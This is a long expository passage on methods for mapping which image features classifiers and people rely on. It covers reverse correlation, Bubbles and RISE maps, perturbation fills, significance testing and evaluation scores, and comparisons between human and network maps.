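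But ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used. If every car in the training set has two visible wheels and the original network uses only the front one, an accurate map will highlight the front wheel. ROAR then removes that wheel from every photograph, and the new network learns to use the rear one. Its accuracy hardly drops, so the accurate map fails the test. Gosselin and Schyns's control experiment has the same weakness, since accuracy alone cannot show which of several sufficient features an observer normally uses.

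The shape of the removed region can also reveal the object's class. If a map always highlights the object's outline, the grey area has the shape of a dog or a car, and a new network can learn to recognise that shape.

Long Bubbles experiments also retrain people, in a sense. Vinette and colleagues' participants needed far fewer holes by the end than at the start. Some of this improvement may have come from learning the ten faces, and some from learning to identify faces from fragments. A map based on the last sessions describes people who are well practiced at a task they never face outside the laboratory.

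### Blurred and generated fills

Instead of retraining the network, the experimenter can look for a fill that the network already handles well. The choice of fill can affect the score more than the differences between maps do. Jia and colleagues repeated their test on wafer defects with blurred pixels instead of zeros. A lower average score in this test means a better map. For one small transformer, the average rose from 0.221 to 0.693, although the maps and the network were the same.

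Zero suits these images because it stands for the background, so setting a defect to zero erases it. Blurring mixes the defect with its surroundings and may leave enough of it for the network to recognise. Zero is harder to justify in a photograph, where it means black, a colour that objects can have.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares eleven fills on one convolutional network. As each fill replaced more of a photograph, the researchers measured how unusual the image had become by its distance from the nearest ordinary example. Some fills made it much more unusual than others. A fill also has to remove information, and the paper attributes unstable rankings of importance maps to fills that don't. These two requirements conflict. Lightly blurring a dog keeps the image fairly natural but leaves the dog recognisable, while covering it with a plain grey square removes the dog but no longer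 looks like a photograph.

Image generators can satisfy both by painting something plausible into the gap. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the region marked as important so that it fits the network's second choice of label. If the network then switches to that label, the region counts as important. In the paper's experiments, the older fills (deleted pixels, blur and average colour) often failed to distinguish real importance maps from random ones. However, repainting a dog's head as a fox's adds evidence for "fox" as well as removing evidence for "dog", so a network that switches labels might have kept its answer if the head had only been removed.

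A generator can also restore what the mask removed. *Back to the Baseline* gives an example with two very different masks, one of random pixels and one with a clear structure. The generator filled the gaps in both with much the same content as the original, so the two maps received identical scores. This is most likely when the mask leaves small clues behind. For example, if random pixels are missing from a wheel, any competent generator will use the remaining pixels to fill in the wheel.

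Generated content does not work as a fill for some networks. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) deals with networks that detect AI-generated images. Filling a region with an image generator adds the traces that such a network detects, so a real photograph would gain evidence of being fake wherever the experimenter tried to remove something.

### Leaving patches out

A transformer can process a masked image without a fill. It turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch and its position. The experimenter can delete the tokens for the hidden patches and run the network on the rest, because the attention weights add up to 1 over however many tokens remain. A convolutional network needs a fill because its filters require a value at every pixel.

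Dropping tokens avoids the false edges and colours of a fill, but *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) probably goes too far in arguing that it avoids missingness bias altogether. A transformer trained only on complete sets of tokens, 196 in a common design, has not been trained on inputs of, say, 40. The tokens also carry their positions, so the shape of the visible area is still available to the network. The experimenter can measure whether this biases the answers by comparing class frequencies, as for a fill.

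### Choosing a fill

The right fill for a masked region depends on what the image would show without the feature. In a wafer image, it would show background, which zero represents exactly. In a street photograph, removing a car should reveal more street, so generated content makes sense as long as the generator does not add another car. For a network that detects traces of image generation, blur or a patch from another real photograph is safer, although the patch's border may also leave traces.

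Before making any maps, the experimenter should run the network on completely filled images and on images with random regions filled. If the network labels plain grey images "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, or if its class frequencies change sharply when random regions are filled, it is responding to the fill. The amount hidden also matters, since a grey fill may be acceptable for one small patch but useless when it covers half of the image.

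The next step is to make the map several times with the same masks but different fills, such as average colour, blur and generated content. Using the same masks ensures that any difference between the maps comes from the fill. A region that is important with all three fills probably matters to the network. A region that appears only with average colour may seem important because that fill creates false edges, and one that disappears only with blur may contain a large, simple shape that survives blurring. Averaging the maps would hide these differences. Agreement between the maps is not conclusive, because they all come from images with the same parts missing, and a network that switches to a spare feature when its usual one is hidden may do so with every fill.

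The remaining check is to test the observer on whole images. If the experimenter trained the network or a classifier on masked images, its accuracy on whole images should be the same as before. The map should also predict what happens when one feature changes and the rest of the image stays visible. If the map shows that a network identifies people by their eyebrows, replacing a face's eyebrows with another person's should change the network's answer more often than replacing the nose.

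The same approach, without noise or holes, could have tested the Bubbles maps of the fragmented Kanizsa pattern. The experimenter would rotate the top-left disc as in a fat pattern and the other three as in a thin one, then show all four. Someone who relies on the top-left disc would answer "fat", while someone who combines three discs would usually answer "thin".

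## Deciding whether a map shows anything

Classification images, Bubbles maps and RISE maps are all made by averaging random patterns, and these averages always have some lighter and darker patches. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2024) point out in *Introducing the brief reverse correlation* that reverse correlation produces an image no matter how few the trials or how meaningless the answers. People also see things in noise, as did the participants who looked for an S and found one. To tell a real feature from an accident, an experimenter has to know how large a value chance would produce, and that depends mostly on the number of trials.

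### How many trials a map needs

Suppose an image has 100 by 100 pixels and the observer gives every pixel a weight of 1. There is no signal and no internal noise, the noise at each pixel has a variance of 1, and the observer answers X whenever the total is above zero. The total has a variance of 10,000, so its standard deviation is 100. On X answers the total averages about 0.8 standard deviations above zero, or 80, so each pixel averages about 0.008. On Y answers each pixel averages about −0.008, so the expected difference between X and Y answers at each pixel is about 0.016.

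The measured difference will miss this value by a chance error, whose typical size is the standard error. With *n* trials, each of the two averages covers about half of them and has a variance of 2/n. The difference between them has a variance of 4/n and a standard error of 2/√n. If we want the expected difference to be four standard errors, then

4 × 2 ÷ √n = 0.016

which makes √n equal to 500 and *n* equal to 250,000. At the pace of Murray and Gold's students, one person would need 170 to 210 hours.

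Most observers use only part of an image, which reduces the number of trials needed. If the observer gives equal weight to *k* pixels and ignores the rest, each of those pixels supplies a larger share of the total, and the requirement drops to about 25 trials per pixel used, or 2,500 trials for 100 pixels. Internal noise raises this number, doubling it if the noise supplies half the variance in the total.

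With only 10,000 trials, the standard error in the first example would be 0.02, larger than the 0.016 we are looking for, so the map would look like noise. But the average of all 10,000 pixels would still be about 0.016, and chance would move that average by only about 0.0002. Even though no single pixel would be reliable, the average would be overwhelming evidence that the observer responds to overall brightness.

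Smoothing applies the same averaging to smaller areas. Averaging the map over squares of 10 by 10 pixels divides the standard error by ten and leaves the expected difference at 0.016, so 2,500 trials are enough. The map then has 100 squares instead of 10,000 pixels. If the observer's template has a light stripe next to a dark one inside the same square, the two cancel, and running more trials won't recover them.

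The experimenter can also make the noise coarse, with one random value for each square. This saves as many trials, and in people it makes internal noise matter much less, because the total now varies with a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 100. But the experimenter must choose the resolution before collecting any data. Larger holes in a Bubbles experiment involve the same tradeoff, since doubling their width leaves about a quarter as many separate places to estimate.

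Duwell and Greenberg, in *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments*, say that such experiments usually need 5,000 to 10,000 trials. Their simulations suggested that fewer would be needed if the noise had the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as the task's images. Studies that test only whether a second group of people can recognise the result need far fewer still. In *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies*, the odds of raters calling an image female were 3.5 times as high for the female images as for the others after 100 trials, 7.0 times after 300 and 8.5 times after 700. Raters judge the whole image, so they can recognise it while most of its pixels are still unreliable.

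### Thousands of pixels, thousands of tests

By the usual test, a result is significant if chance would produce one as large less than 5% of the time, which corresponds to about two standard errors. A map of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values, so about 3,277 of them will be significant even if the observer answers at random. If the map is smoothed with a blur 20 pixels wide, these values form some 15 to 20 blobs, each big enough to be mistaken for an eye in a picture of a face.

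The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for this map to about 4.9 standard errors. A pixel whose expected value is four standard errors would pass only about one time in six. The correction is too strict for a smoothed map, because neighbouring pixels share most of their noise and so give fewer than 65,536 independent chances of a false alarm.

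Random field theory takes the smoothness into account. Statisticians had developed it for brain scans, and in 2005 Chauvin and colleagues, among them Gosselin and Schyns, adapted it to classification images and Bubbles maps. Instead of counting pixels, the theory estimates how many separate islands would rise above a threshold *t* by chance:

expected islands ≈ 0.176 × R × t × e^(−t²/2)

Here *R* is the area of the map divided by the square of the blur's width at half its height, and *t* is in standard errors. With a blur of 20 pixels, *R* is about 164. At a threshold of 4.1 the formula gives 0.026 islands, and counting dips as well as peaks doubles that to about 0.05. The experimenter can therefore use 4.1 instead of 4.9 and keep the risk of any false feature in the whole map at about 5%. The formula assumes that the noise in the map is smooth and follows a bell curve, which is reasonable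 for a blurred map from thousands of trials but not for an unblurred one.

A cluster test suits features that are broad and faint. The experimenter picks a lower threshold, such as 2.7, and tests whether any connected region above it is larger than chance would produce. If the map reaches 3 standard errors over a wide area of the cheek, that area can pass the test even though no pixel in it reaches 4.1. But the result applies to the whole region, so a significant cluster that covers an eye and part of the nose doesn't establish that the observer used the nose.

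Permutation tests make fewer assumptions. The experimenter shuffles the answers among the trials, which breaks their link to the noise or masks, then recomputes the map and records its largest value. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large a peak can arise by chance. A peak in the real map that exceeds 950 of the recorded values is significant at the 5% level for the map as a whole. Recording the largest cluster in each shuffled map instead gives a permutation version of the cluster test. A network doesn't need to process any more images for these tests, because the shuffling reuses its recorded scores.

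The shuffling must leave other differences between trials in place. The experimenter should therefore exchange answers only between trials that have the same number of holes (in a Bubbles experiment) or the same signal (in a noise experiment).

None of these corrections helps an experimenter who picks the brightest spot on the map and then tests only that spot on the same data. Among 100 independent places with no effect, the chance that at least one passes the ordinary 5% test is over 99%. Choosing the region from half the trials and testing it on the other half avoids this problem.

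### When one group makes the images and another rates them

Social psychologists often skip the tests on pixels and ask people what they see. In the first phase, participants choose between noisy faces, and the researcher averages the faces they chose. In the second, new participants rate the averages. Schmitz and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Dotsch and colleagues, in which people with low, moderate and high prejudice chose the more Moroccan-looking of two faces. The more prejudiced the group, the more negatively other people judged its average face.

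*Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure* (Cone and colleagues, 2020) found that this design produces too many false positives. Two groups of people with identical ideas will still produce slightly different average images, because the groups contain different individuals who saw different noise. If the raters can see the difference, the ratings will differ significantly. Adding raters makes the comparison of those two images more precise, but it doesn't show whether two new groups would produce the same difference. According to Schmitz and colleagues, the paper estimated that about 66% of past studies might have inflated false positive rates.

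DeBruine's simulation in *Composite Images* shows the same error with heights. DeBruine drew 20 imaginary women from one population, assigned half to odd birthdays and half to even ones, and averaged each half. By chance the averages were 161.2 and 156.7 centimetres, but a test on the individual women found no significant difference. DeBruine then simulated 100 observers, who judged heights with an error of 10 centimetres and compared only the two averages. Sixty-five picked the odd-birthday average as taller, which was highly significant (p = 0.004) even though the population has no such difference.

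That was a single draw, but we can calculate how often it would happen. With ten women in each average and a standard deviation of 5.7 centimetres between women, the averages typically differ by about 2.5 centimetres. If 100 observers estimated both heights and the researcher tested the difference between their mean estimates, the result would be significant about 34% of the time, rising to about 73% with 1,000 observers. Both figures should be 5%. In *Fixing the Stimulus-as-a-Fixed-Effect Fallacy in Forensically Valid Face-Composite Research*, Lewis ran the usual analysis on random data for a related design, in which eyewitnesses construct faces and other people try to name them, and got a significant effect 20% of the time.

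The published record is consistent with a problem of this kind. In *The Mind's "Aye"?*, Axt, Siemers and colleagues collected 148 analyses from 32 two-phase studies of social groups. About 85% had found reliable differences, and most research of this kind had used group averages. When Axt and colleagues asked people directly what they thought of the same groups, the answers supported 55% of the original conclusions, and effect sizes from the two methods were unrelated. The other 45% aren't necessarily false, since people may hold images of a group that they would not express in words. Journals also prefer positive results, which may have raised the 85% figure.

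Some researchers have tried to support results from group averages with extra checks. *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations* compares the averages pixel by pixel to see whether their physical similarity fits both the predictions and the ratings. The similarity fit both in two of the three studies and did so less clearly in the third. A better solution is to have each participant's image rated separately, so that the analysis includes differences between participants. *De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations* does this with 527 images from 527 participants and presents the group averages only as illustrations.

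Making a separate image for each person also avoids averaging the judgements of people who disagree. Albohn and colleagues had 99 people judge 120 faces. The judges' shared views of how the faces differed explained about 60% of the reliable variation in judgements of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4% for trustworthiness, so an average "trustworthy face" may match hardly anyone's idea of one.

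One person's classification image is noisy, and making it usually takes 300 to 1,000 trials. Schmitz and colleagues show participants 12 or 20 noisy faces at a time instead of two, so that at least one is likely to resemble what the person has in mind. This worked at least as well as the traditional method in their two experiments, in which Americans looked for a Chinese-looking face. They also recommend infoVal, a score that compares an individual's image with what random answers would produce. An image that scores above 1.96 counts as more than noise. The first published simulations of infoVal used an incorrect computation, so the early estimates of its error rates are unreliable.

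Experiments on networks can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher trains one network on photographs and another on drawings, makes maps for 10,000 images and finds a significant difference. The images here correspond to the raters. The result shows only that these two networks differ, because networks of the same design also differ when they start training from different random weights. A claim about the effect of training on photographs rather than drawings needs several networks of each kind. Jia and colleagues, for instance, repeated their main tests on wafer defects with three random starts.

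### Noise in a RISE map

Petsiuk and colleagues show some RISE maps that highlight the important features but also have blotches over the background. They attribute the blotches partly to the limited number of masks.

We can estimate the size of the error by treating each location as either fully visible or fully hidden. Suppose a location has no effect on the score, and the score averages 0.5 over 8,000 masks with a standard deviation of 0.3. Chance will still move that location's value up or down by about 0.0065 compared with the rest of the map. Dividing by how often the location was actually visible, as Bubbles does, cuts the error to about 0.0034. Without that division, reaching the same error would take about 30,000 masks in total.

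The correction matters even more when the network is confident. If the score averages 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the correction reduces the error from about 0.011 to 0.0006. Part of the speckle in RISE maps of easily recognised objects can therefore be avoided without extra computation.

Repeating the map with new masks shows how much noise is left, but a repeatable map can still reflect the mask as much as the network. Brunke and colleagues made RISE maps with different fills for the masked pixels, keeping only images for which repeated runs agreed. In one picture of a bird, the map marked the left wing as important with one fill and the feet with another.

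### Deletion and insertion scores

Significance tests can't compare two methods of making maps, so Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores. The deletion score is the network's average probability for a class as pixels are removed in order of importance, or the area under a curve of that probability against the share of pixels removed. Jia and colleagues later used it on wafer defects. If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each fifth of the image is removed, the area is 0.17. If another map's order makes it fall from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the area is 0.45. The first map's lower score is better because it means the pixels that mattered to the network were ranked first.

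For the insertion score, the program starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order. A high score is good. Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with LIME, a sliding patch and Grad-CAM, a version of the class activation map that uses gradients to weight each activation map.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
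|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding patch | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE did best in all four columns. On ResNet-50, its deletion score varied by only 0.0005 between three runs, so the lead is not due to chance. But the score is an average over many photographs, and it can be stable even if the individual maps are not. RISE also used more samples than LIME, with 8,000 masks on ResNet-50 compared with LIME's 1,000 samples.

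The larger problem is that RISE and the deletion test do nearly the same thing to an image. RISE gives a region a high value if the score tends to be lower when the region is set to zero. The deletion test then sets that region to zero and gives the map a better result if the score drops. The result is the same whether the network has lost something it was using or the fill has misled it. For example, if the fill creates false edges at the dark border of a medical scan, RISE may mark the border as important, and deleting it early will then improve RISE's result. Grad-CAM hides no part of the image, so it would not mark the border because of these false edges. It may describe more accurately how the network handles the whole scan and still get a worse result.

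Petsiuk and colleagues chose the fill for the deletion test "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". They rejected blur for this test because a good network can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. A program that searched directly for the pixels whose removal lowers the score fastest would do even better on the test, but it might find the sort of meaningless patterns that Fong and Vedaldi had to suppress in their optimised masks. Beyond some point, a better deletion score may therefore mean a worse explanation.

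The scores can't be compared between networks either. All four methods have better deletion scores on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the values are better for ResNet-50, which they expected because it classifies photographs more accurately, but this is true only of insertion. A network that loses confidence as soon as anything is missing will get a low deletion score with almost any map. To allow for this, an experimenter can delete the pixels in random order and report how much each map improves on that.

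Jia and colleagues audited the scores on four networks for wafer defects. With zeros as the fill, the small transformer's attention map scored better than the Grad-CAM maps of the other three networks. With blur, the order of the network types reversed. They similarly conclude that a score describes a particular combination of network, method and fill, and that nobody should report it as a property of the method alone. A method that stays ahead with several fills, including some it did not use to make its maps, has better evidence behind it than one with a large lead on a single fill.

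### Randomising the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and making the maps again at each stage. A network stores what it learned in its weights, so a map that stays the same after they are randomized cannot be showing what the network learned.

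Some popular maps barely changed. Guided backpropagation, which traces a class score back to the pixels while dropping negative values, still produced a crisp outline of the object after the upper layers had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues noted that a simple edge detector, which uses no class information, produces similar pictures. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, so they passed the test.

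Critics accept the reasoning but question how much the results prove. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of pictures affects the results. If a picture contains only the object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. In 2023 Binder and colleagues argued that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and the strongest activations there tend to still dominate the output, so even an accurate map should keep some of its old shape. They also argued that noisy, uninformative maps do well on the test because they change so easily.

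RISE and Bubbles pass the test almost automatically, because they use only the network's outputs, and once those are meaningless, so is the map. The test is most useful for rejecting methods that use the network's internals, and a method that passes still needs separate evidence that its maps are right.

### Maps that look sensible

Researchers often judge a map by whether it highlights what a person would look at. The pointing game measures this by counting a hit when the map's highest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, RISE's maps scored a hit 87% of the time with VGG-16, compared with 80% for the next best method. With ResNet-50, they scored 89%, slightly below the 91% for a class activation map.

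Petsiuk and colleagues report these figures but warn against relying on them. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, an accurate map will highlight the road and count as a miss, while a map that wrongly highlights the car will count as a hit. Photographers also tend to put the subject near the middle, so a map that always pointed to the centre of the picture would score well without using the network at all.

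A sensible-looking map is weaker evidence the more often the method would produce one anyway. Suppose a method highlights the object 90% of the time when the network relies on the object, and 70% of the time when the network relies on the background, because objects have strong edges. Someone who thought the two equally likely should raise the probability that the network relies on the object from 50% to only 56% if the map highlights the object. If it highlights the background instead, they should raise the probability that the network relies on the background from 50% to 75%.

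The map of the husky classifier that highlighted snow was of this second kind, because it looked wrong but correctly described a network that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained badly. When experimenters build in a cue and know where it is, they can count how often a method finds it. They can also get the two percentages that the calculation needs, which nobody can get from maps of a network whose cues are unknown.

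## Comparing a person's map with a network's

Researchers often map a person and a network to find out whether the two recognise things in the same way, because they can give the same answer for different reasons. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person and a network that both label a picture "horse", although the network has learned to respond to a watermark on the horse photographs in its training set. A map of each observer would reveal the difference, but maps can also differ for reasons unrelated to how the observers work.

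### What a fair comparison requires

The person and the network should see the same pictures, do the same task and choose from the same answers. Networks are usually trained to give a different set of answers, such as the names of 1,000 kinds of object. Researchers therefore replace the last layer with one trained to give only the answers people could choose, and keep the other weights fixed. The resulting map describes the original layers and the new one together, so it depends partly on the examples used to train the new layer.

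The task should also be about equally hard for the person and the network. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy can look like a difference in strategy. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, compares how often two observers are right or wrong on the same images with how often this would happen by chance given their accuracies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, show that if one observer's accuracy is 30 percentage points higher than the other's, kappa cannot exceed 0.45, however similar the observers are in other ways.

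The experimenter should make both maps by the same method and find out how well they could possibly agree. Chance error makes even identical observers' maps differ. A map's reliability is its correlation with a second map made from the same number of new trials. If the errors are independent, then

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of map 1 × reliability of map 2)

If the human map has a reliability of 0.5 and the network's map, made from millions of trials, has a reliability of almost 1, the two maps would correlate at only about 0.71 even if the person and the network had the same template. This is the ceiling, so a measured correlation of 0.7 would be almost perfect agreement.

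A ceiling can also allow for real differences between people. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes judging models by comparing the difference between a model and a brain with the difference between two individuals' brains.

### What a group average hides

If a face is divided into ten regions, and half of a large group of people use only the left eye while the other half use only the mouth, the group's average map shows both regions equally. A network that gives the eye and the mouth equal weight will correlate perfectly with this average, although nobody in the group uses both. The usual ceiling, which is the correlation between the average maps of two random halves of the group, doesn't reveal the problem. Each half contains about the same mixture of people, so the two maps agree almost perfectly.

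Comparing individual maps is better, but averaging their correlations can still mislead. The network's map has a correlation of 0.67 with each person's map. The maps of two people who use the same region have a correlation of 1, and the maps of two who use different regions have a correlation of −0.11, so the average over pairs of people is about 0.44. By this measure, the network agrees with people more than they agree with each other. Only the individual correlations show that people fall into two groups and that the network belongs to neither.

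Real observers differ in this way. Daube et al. asked people to rate how closely faces resembled colleagues they knew. A network fitted to one person predicted that person's ratings better than another person's ratings did. Fitted networks can therefore exceed a ceiling based on agreement between people.

### Sorting faces into men and women

In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* (2021), Song, Qu and colleagues measured classification images for people and for VGG-Face, a network trained on more than two million photographs to identify 2,662 people. They gave VGG-Face a new last layer with two outputs, male and female, and trained this layer on 21,458 photographs of 52 people. The network then correctly classified 98.6% of photographs of other people.

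Every trial showed the same face, halfway between the average man and the average woman, with a new noise pattern added, so only the noise could change a network's answer. Each pattern was made of stripes of five widths, with 4,092 random amplitudes in all. VGG-Face classified 20,000 of these noisy faces as male or female. Sixteen students classified 1,000 each, seeing each face for one second and taking about an hour. To make each map, Song and colleagues subtracted the average noise on "male" answers from the average noise on "female" answers. VGG-Face's map and the students' pooled map had a correlation of 0.73.

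Song and colleagues repeated the procedure with AlexNet, which had learned to classify objects. After the same retraining, it classified 89.3% of test photographs correctly, but its map had a correlation of −0.04 with the students'. VGG-16, which has the same design as VGG-Face but had learned to classify objects like AlexNet, also produced a map quite unlike the students'. They conclude that a network needs experience in identifying individual faces to represent gender as people do.

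The table gives the correlation with the human map for each stripe width. In the last column, we use the number of amplitudes to estimate roughly how large a correlation between two unrelated maps would typically be.

| Cycles per image | Amplitudes | VGG-Face | AlexNet | Typical by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 192 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
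| 16 | 768 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The agreement between VGG-Face and people in the two coarsest bands is much too strong to be chance. Song and colleagues also say that the two use different information in the finer bands, but this is less certain. Only 12 of the 4,092 amplitudes had a significant effect on the students' answers, and nine of those were in the two coarsest bands. For VGG-Face, 104 did, none of them in the finest band. When both maps are mostly chance error, they will correlate weakly even if the observers use the same detail. Making separate maps for two halves of the students and correlating them band by band would show how much agreement was possible, but Song and colleagues don't report this. Their result doesn't conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that their network relied on coarser bands than people do, because that network had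 to identify faces, and people depend more on coarse information when judging gender than when identifying faces.

The AlexNet result is harder to interpret. Song and colleagues used each map as a template to sort 26,902 real faces. The average scores of women and men differed by 1.62 standard deviations with VGG-Face's map and by 1.58 with the human map. With AlexNet's map, the difference was 0.35 standard deviations in the wrong direction. AlexNet classifies most photographs correctly, so this map can't be the rule it applies to them. The experiment shows that AlexNet and people respond differently to noise on an ambiguous face, but they may still use some of the same information in ordinary photographs.

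### Fat and thin squares for a network

In *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours* (2018), Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues gave AlexNet the fat-or-thin task, in which noise along the illusory sides of a square changes people's answers. They replaced AlexNet's last layer with a single unit and trained its connections on 22,000 images in which curved lines joined the discs. The network misclassified 2.7% of new images of this kind.

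They then tested it on 100,000 noisy images with lines between the discs and another 100,000 without, adjusting the contrast so that the network was right about 75% of the time. They mapped the correlation between the noise at each pixel and the unit's value, partly because an earlier version had favoured the answer "fat". When the lines were present, the unit's value correlated with noise on both the lines and the discs. When they were absent, it correlated only with noise on the discs, although the lines had been useful in every training image.

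This comparison matches the human experiment well in task, difficulty and analysis, but people saw each pattern only briefly, and AlexNet has no equivalent of a time limit. Baker and colleagues admit that people with unlimited time might judge the discs alone, but think it unlikely because the illusion is so strong. They also point out that classification images assume a linear observer. The squares in the training images varied in position, and if the network learned to tolerate such shifts, the effects of noise could cancel, as they probably did for Ahumada and Beard's fine stripes. Baker and colleagues report similar results from a preliminary regression analysis, but a regression with one weight per pixel could have the same problem.

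Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, object that a classification image cannot show what happens inside a network, which an experimenter can examine directly. They showed the Inception network a complete triangle, its three corners with gaps between them, and the same corners turned out of line. In the next-to-last layer, the aligned corners produced activations more like the complete triangle's than the misaligned corners did. This effect grew as the visible edges got longer, as similar effects do in people. It disappeared in networks trained on white noise or on photographs with scrambled pixels.

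An untrained network also showed a weaker version of the effect, so some of it comes from the network's design. Kim and colleagues accept that the behavioural difference Baker and colleagues found still needs an explanation. Both results can be right, since a network may treat three corners as similar to a triangle without responding to noise in the gaps.

The choice of shape also matters. Salvatella, Farndale Wright and Clayton (2026), in *Seeing what is not there*, trained networks to outline geometric shapes, then tested them on illusory ones. The best network, which had also learned to complete partly hidden shapes, found 28% of the illusory shapes. It found 62% of the hexagons but only 4% of the squares and 5% of the triangles. None of the networks reported a shape in control images where people see none. Earlier studies mostly used squares and triangles, so a network that fails the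 fat-or-thin task might still detect other illusory shapes.

Baker and colleagues had suggested that networks might need feedback from later layers to earlier ones. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) likewise concludes that feedback is critical, after comparing a network that has it with several that don't. In Salvatella and colleagues' experiments, a version without top-down connections still found some of the shapes, though only 3%. Their networks are still technically feedforward, because the top-down connections carry information from coarse activation maps to finer ones in a single pass.

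### Do equal predictions rest on equal features?

Daube et al. generated faces with a computer model that controls three-dimensional shape and surface colouring separately. Fourteen people saw six random faces at a time, chose the one most like a particular colleague and rated the resemblance on a six-point scale. They did this 1,800 times for each of four colleagues.

The researchers trained five networks on about three million generated faces. The networks shared a basic design but had different goals:

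- One learned to give similar activations to pictures of the same person.
- One learned to name the person.
- One learned to name the person and also to report other properties, such as age and viewing angle.
- One learned to compress a picture and redraw it.
- One learned to redraw the face from the front, whatever the angle of the original.

For each participant and colleague, the researchers found the weights that best predicted the ratings from the activations in each network's most compressed layer. They tested the predictions on ratings they had not used for fitting.

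The network that redrew faces from the front predicted the ratings best, closely followed by the other redrawing network. The better a network did, the more its predictions overlapped, trial by trial, with predictions made directly from the shape settings. The colour settings could not predict the ratings. Daube et al. also used reverse correlation to reconstruct the face that each fitted model treated as most like a colleague. The front-view network's reconstructions were closest to those from people.

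The results so far suggest that the networks with the best predictions relied on the same features as people. But a much simpler model, which described each picture as a mixture of 512 patterns of pixels, did almost as well and seemed to use the same shape features. The models differed when they and 12 new people had to recognise the colleagues in altered pictures. When the faces were turned 30 degrees to either side, the pixel model did badly and the front-view network stayed closest to people. But when the faces were aged to 80, the pixel model did slightly better than any network.

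The fitted weights are a weakness of this approach. Attempts to predict the ratings without fitting failed, so each reconstruction describes a network adjusted to imitate a particular person. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, show how this kind of fitting can hide differences between networks. They fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices of the odd one out among three photographs. They then generated artificial choices with one fitted network, fitted all 20 to these, and checked whether the network that had made the choices predicted them best. It did less than 80% of the time, even with millions of artificial choices.

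A tie between networks may show only that the images were poorly suited to telling them apart. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. They compared the answers with six networks of the same design, choosing the best layer of each but fitting no weights. With random synthetic faces seen from the front, no network was significantly better than another. When the researchers selected pairs on which the networks disagreed, two networks did clearly worse than the other four. All six remained below the ceiling set by agreement between people.

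### Regions that people choose to reveal

Measuring a separate classification image for each of thousands of photographs would take far too many trials. Researchers have instead used two online games, Clicktionary and ClickMe, to find out which regions people consider useful. One player selects parts of a photograph. These parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to recognise the object as quickly as possible. The partner is another person in Clicktionary and a network in ClickMe. A region's value is the probability that players select it. Clicktionary covers 200 photographs and ClickMe covers 196,499.

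In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared the ClickMe maps with maps from 84 networks. They made the network maps from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change at each pixel would alter the output. People's maps concentrated on parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the background.

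The average maps from two random halves of the players had a correlation of 0.66, and Fel and colleagues expressed each network's correlation with people as a percentage of this figure. DenseNet121 agreed most with people, at 38%. Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 tended to agree less. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, got 85.8% of ImageNet photographs right but had an agreement score of 22%, the same as BagNet33, which got 63% right.

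These percentages are probably too high, because averaging all the players removes more chance error than averaging half of them. By the formula for the ceiling, a perfect model of what players have in common would correlate with the full average at about 0.89, and so would score 135%. Measured against 0.89, DenseNet121's agreement is about 28%, though the order of the networks doesn't change. Half of the networks also did no better than a single map, the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is brightest near the centre whatever the photograph shows.

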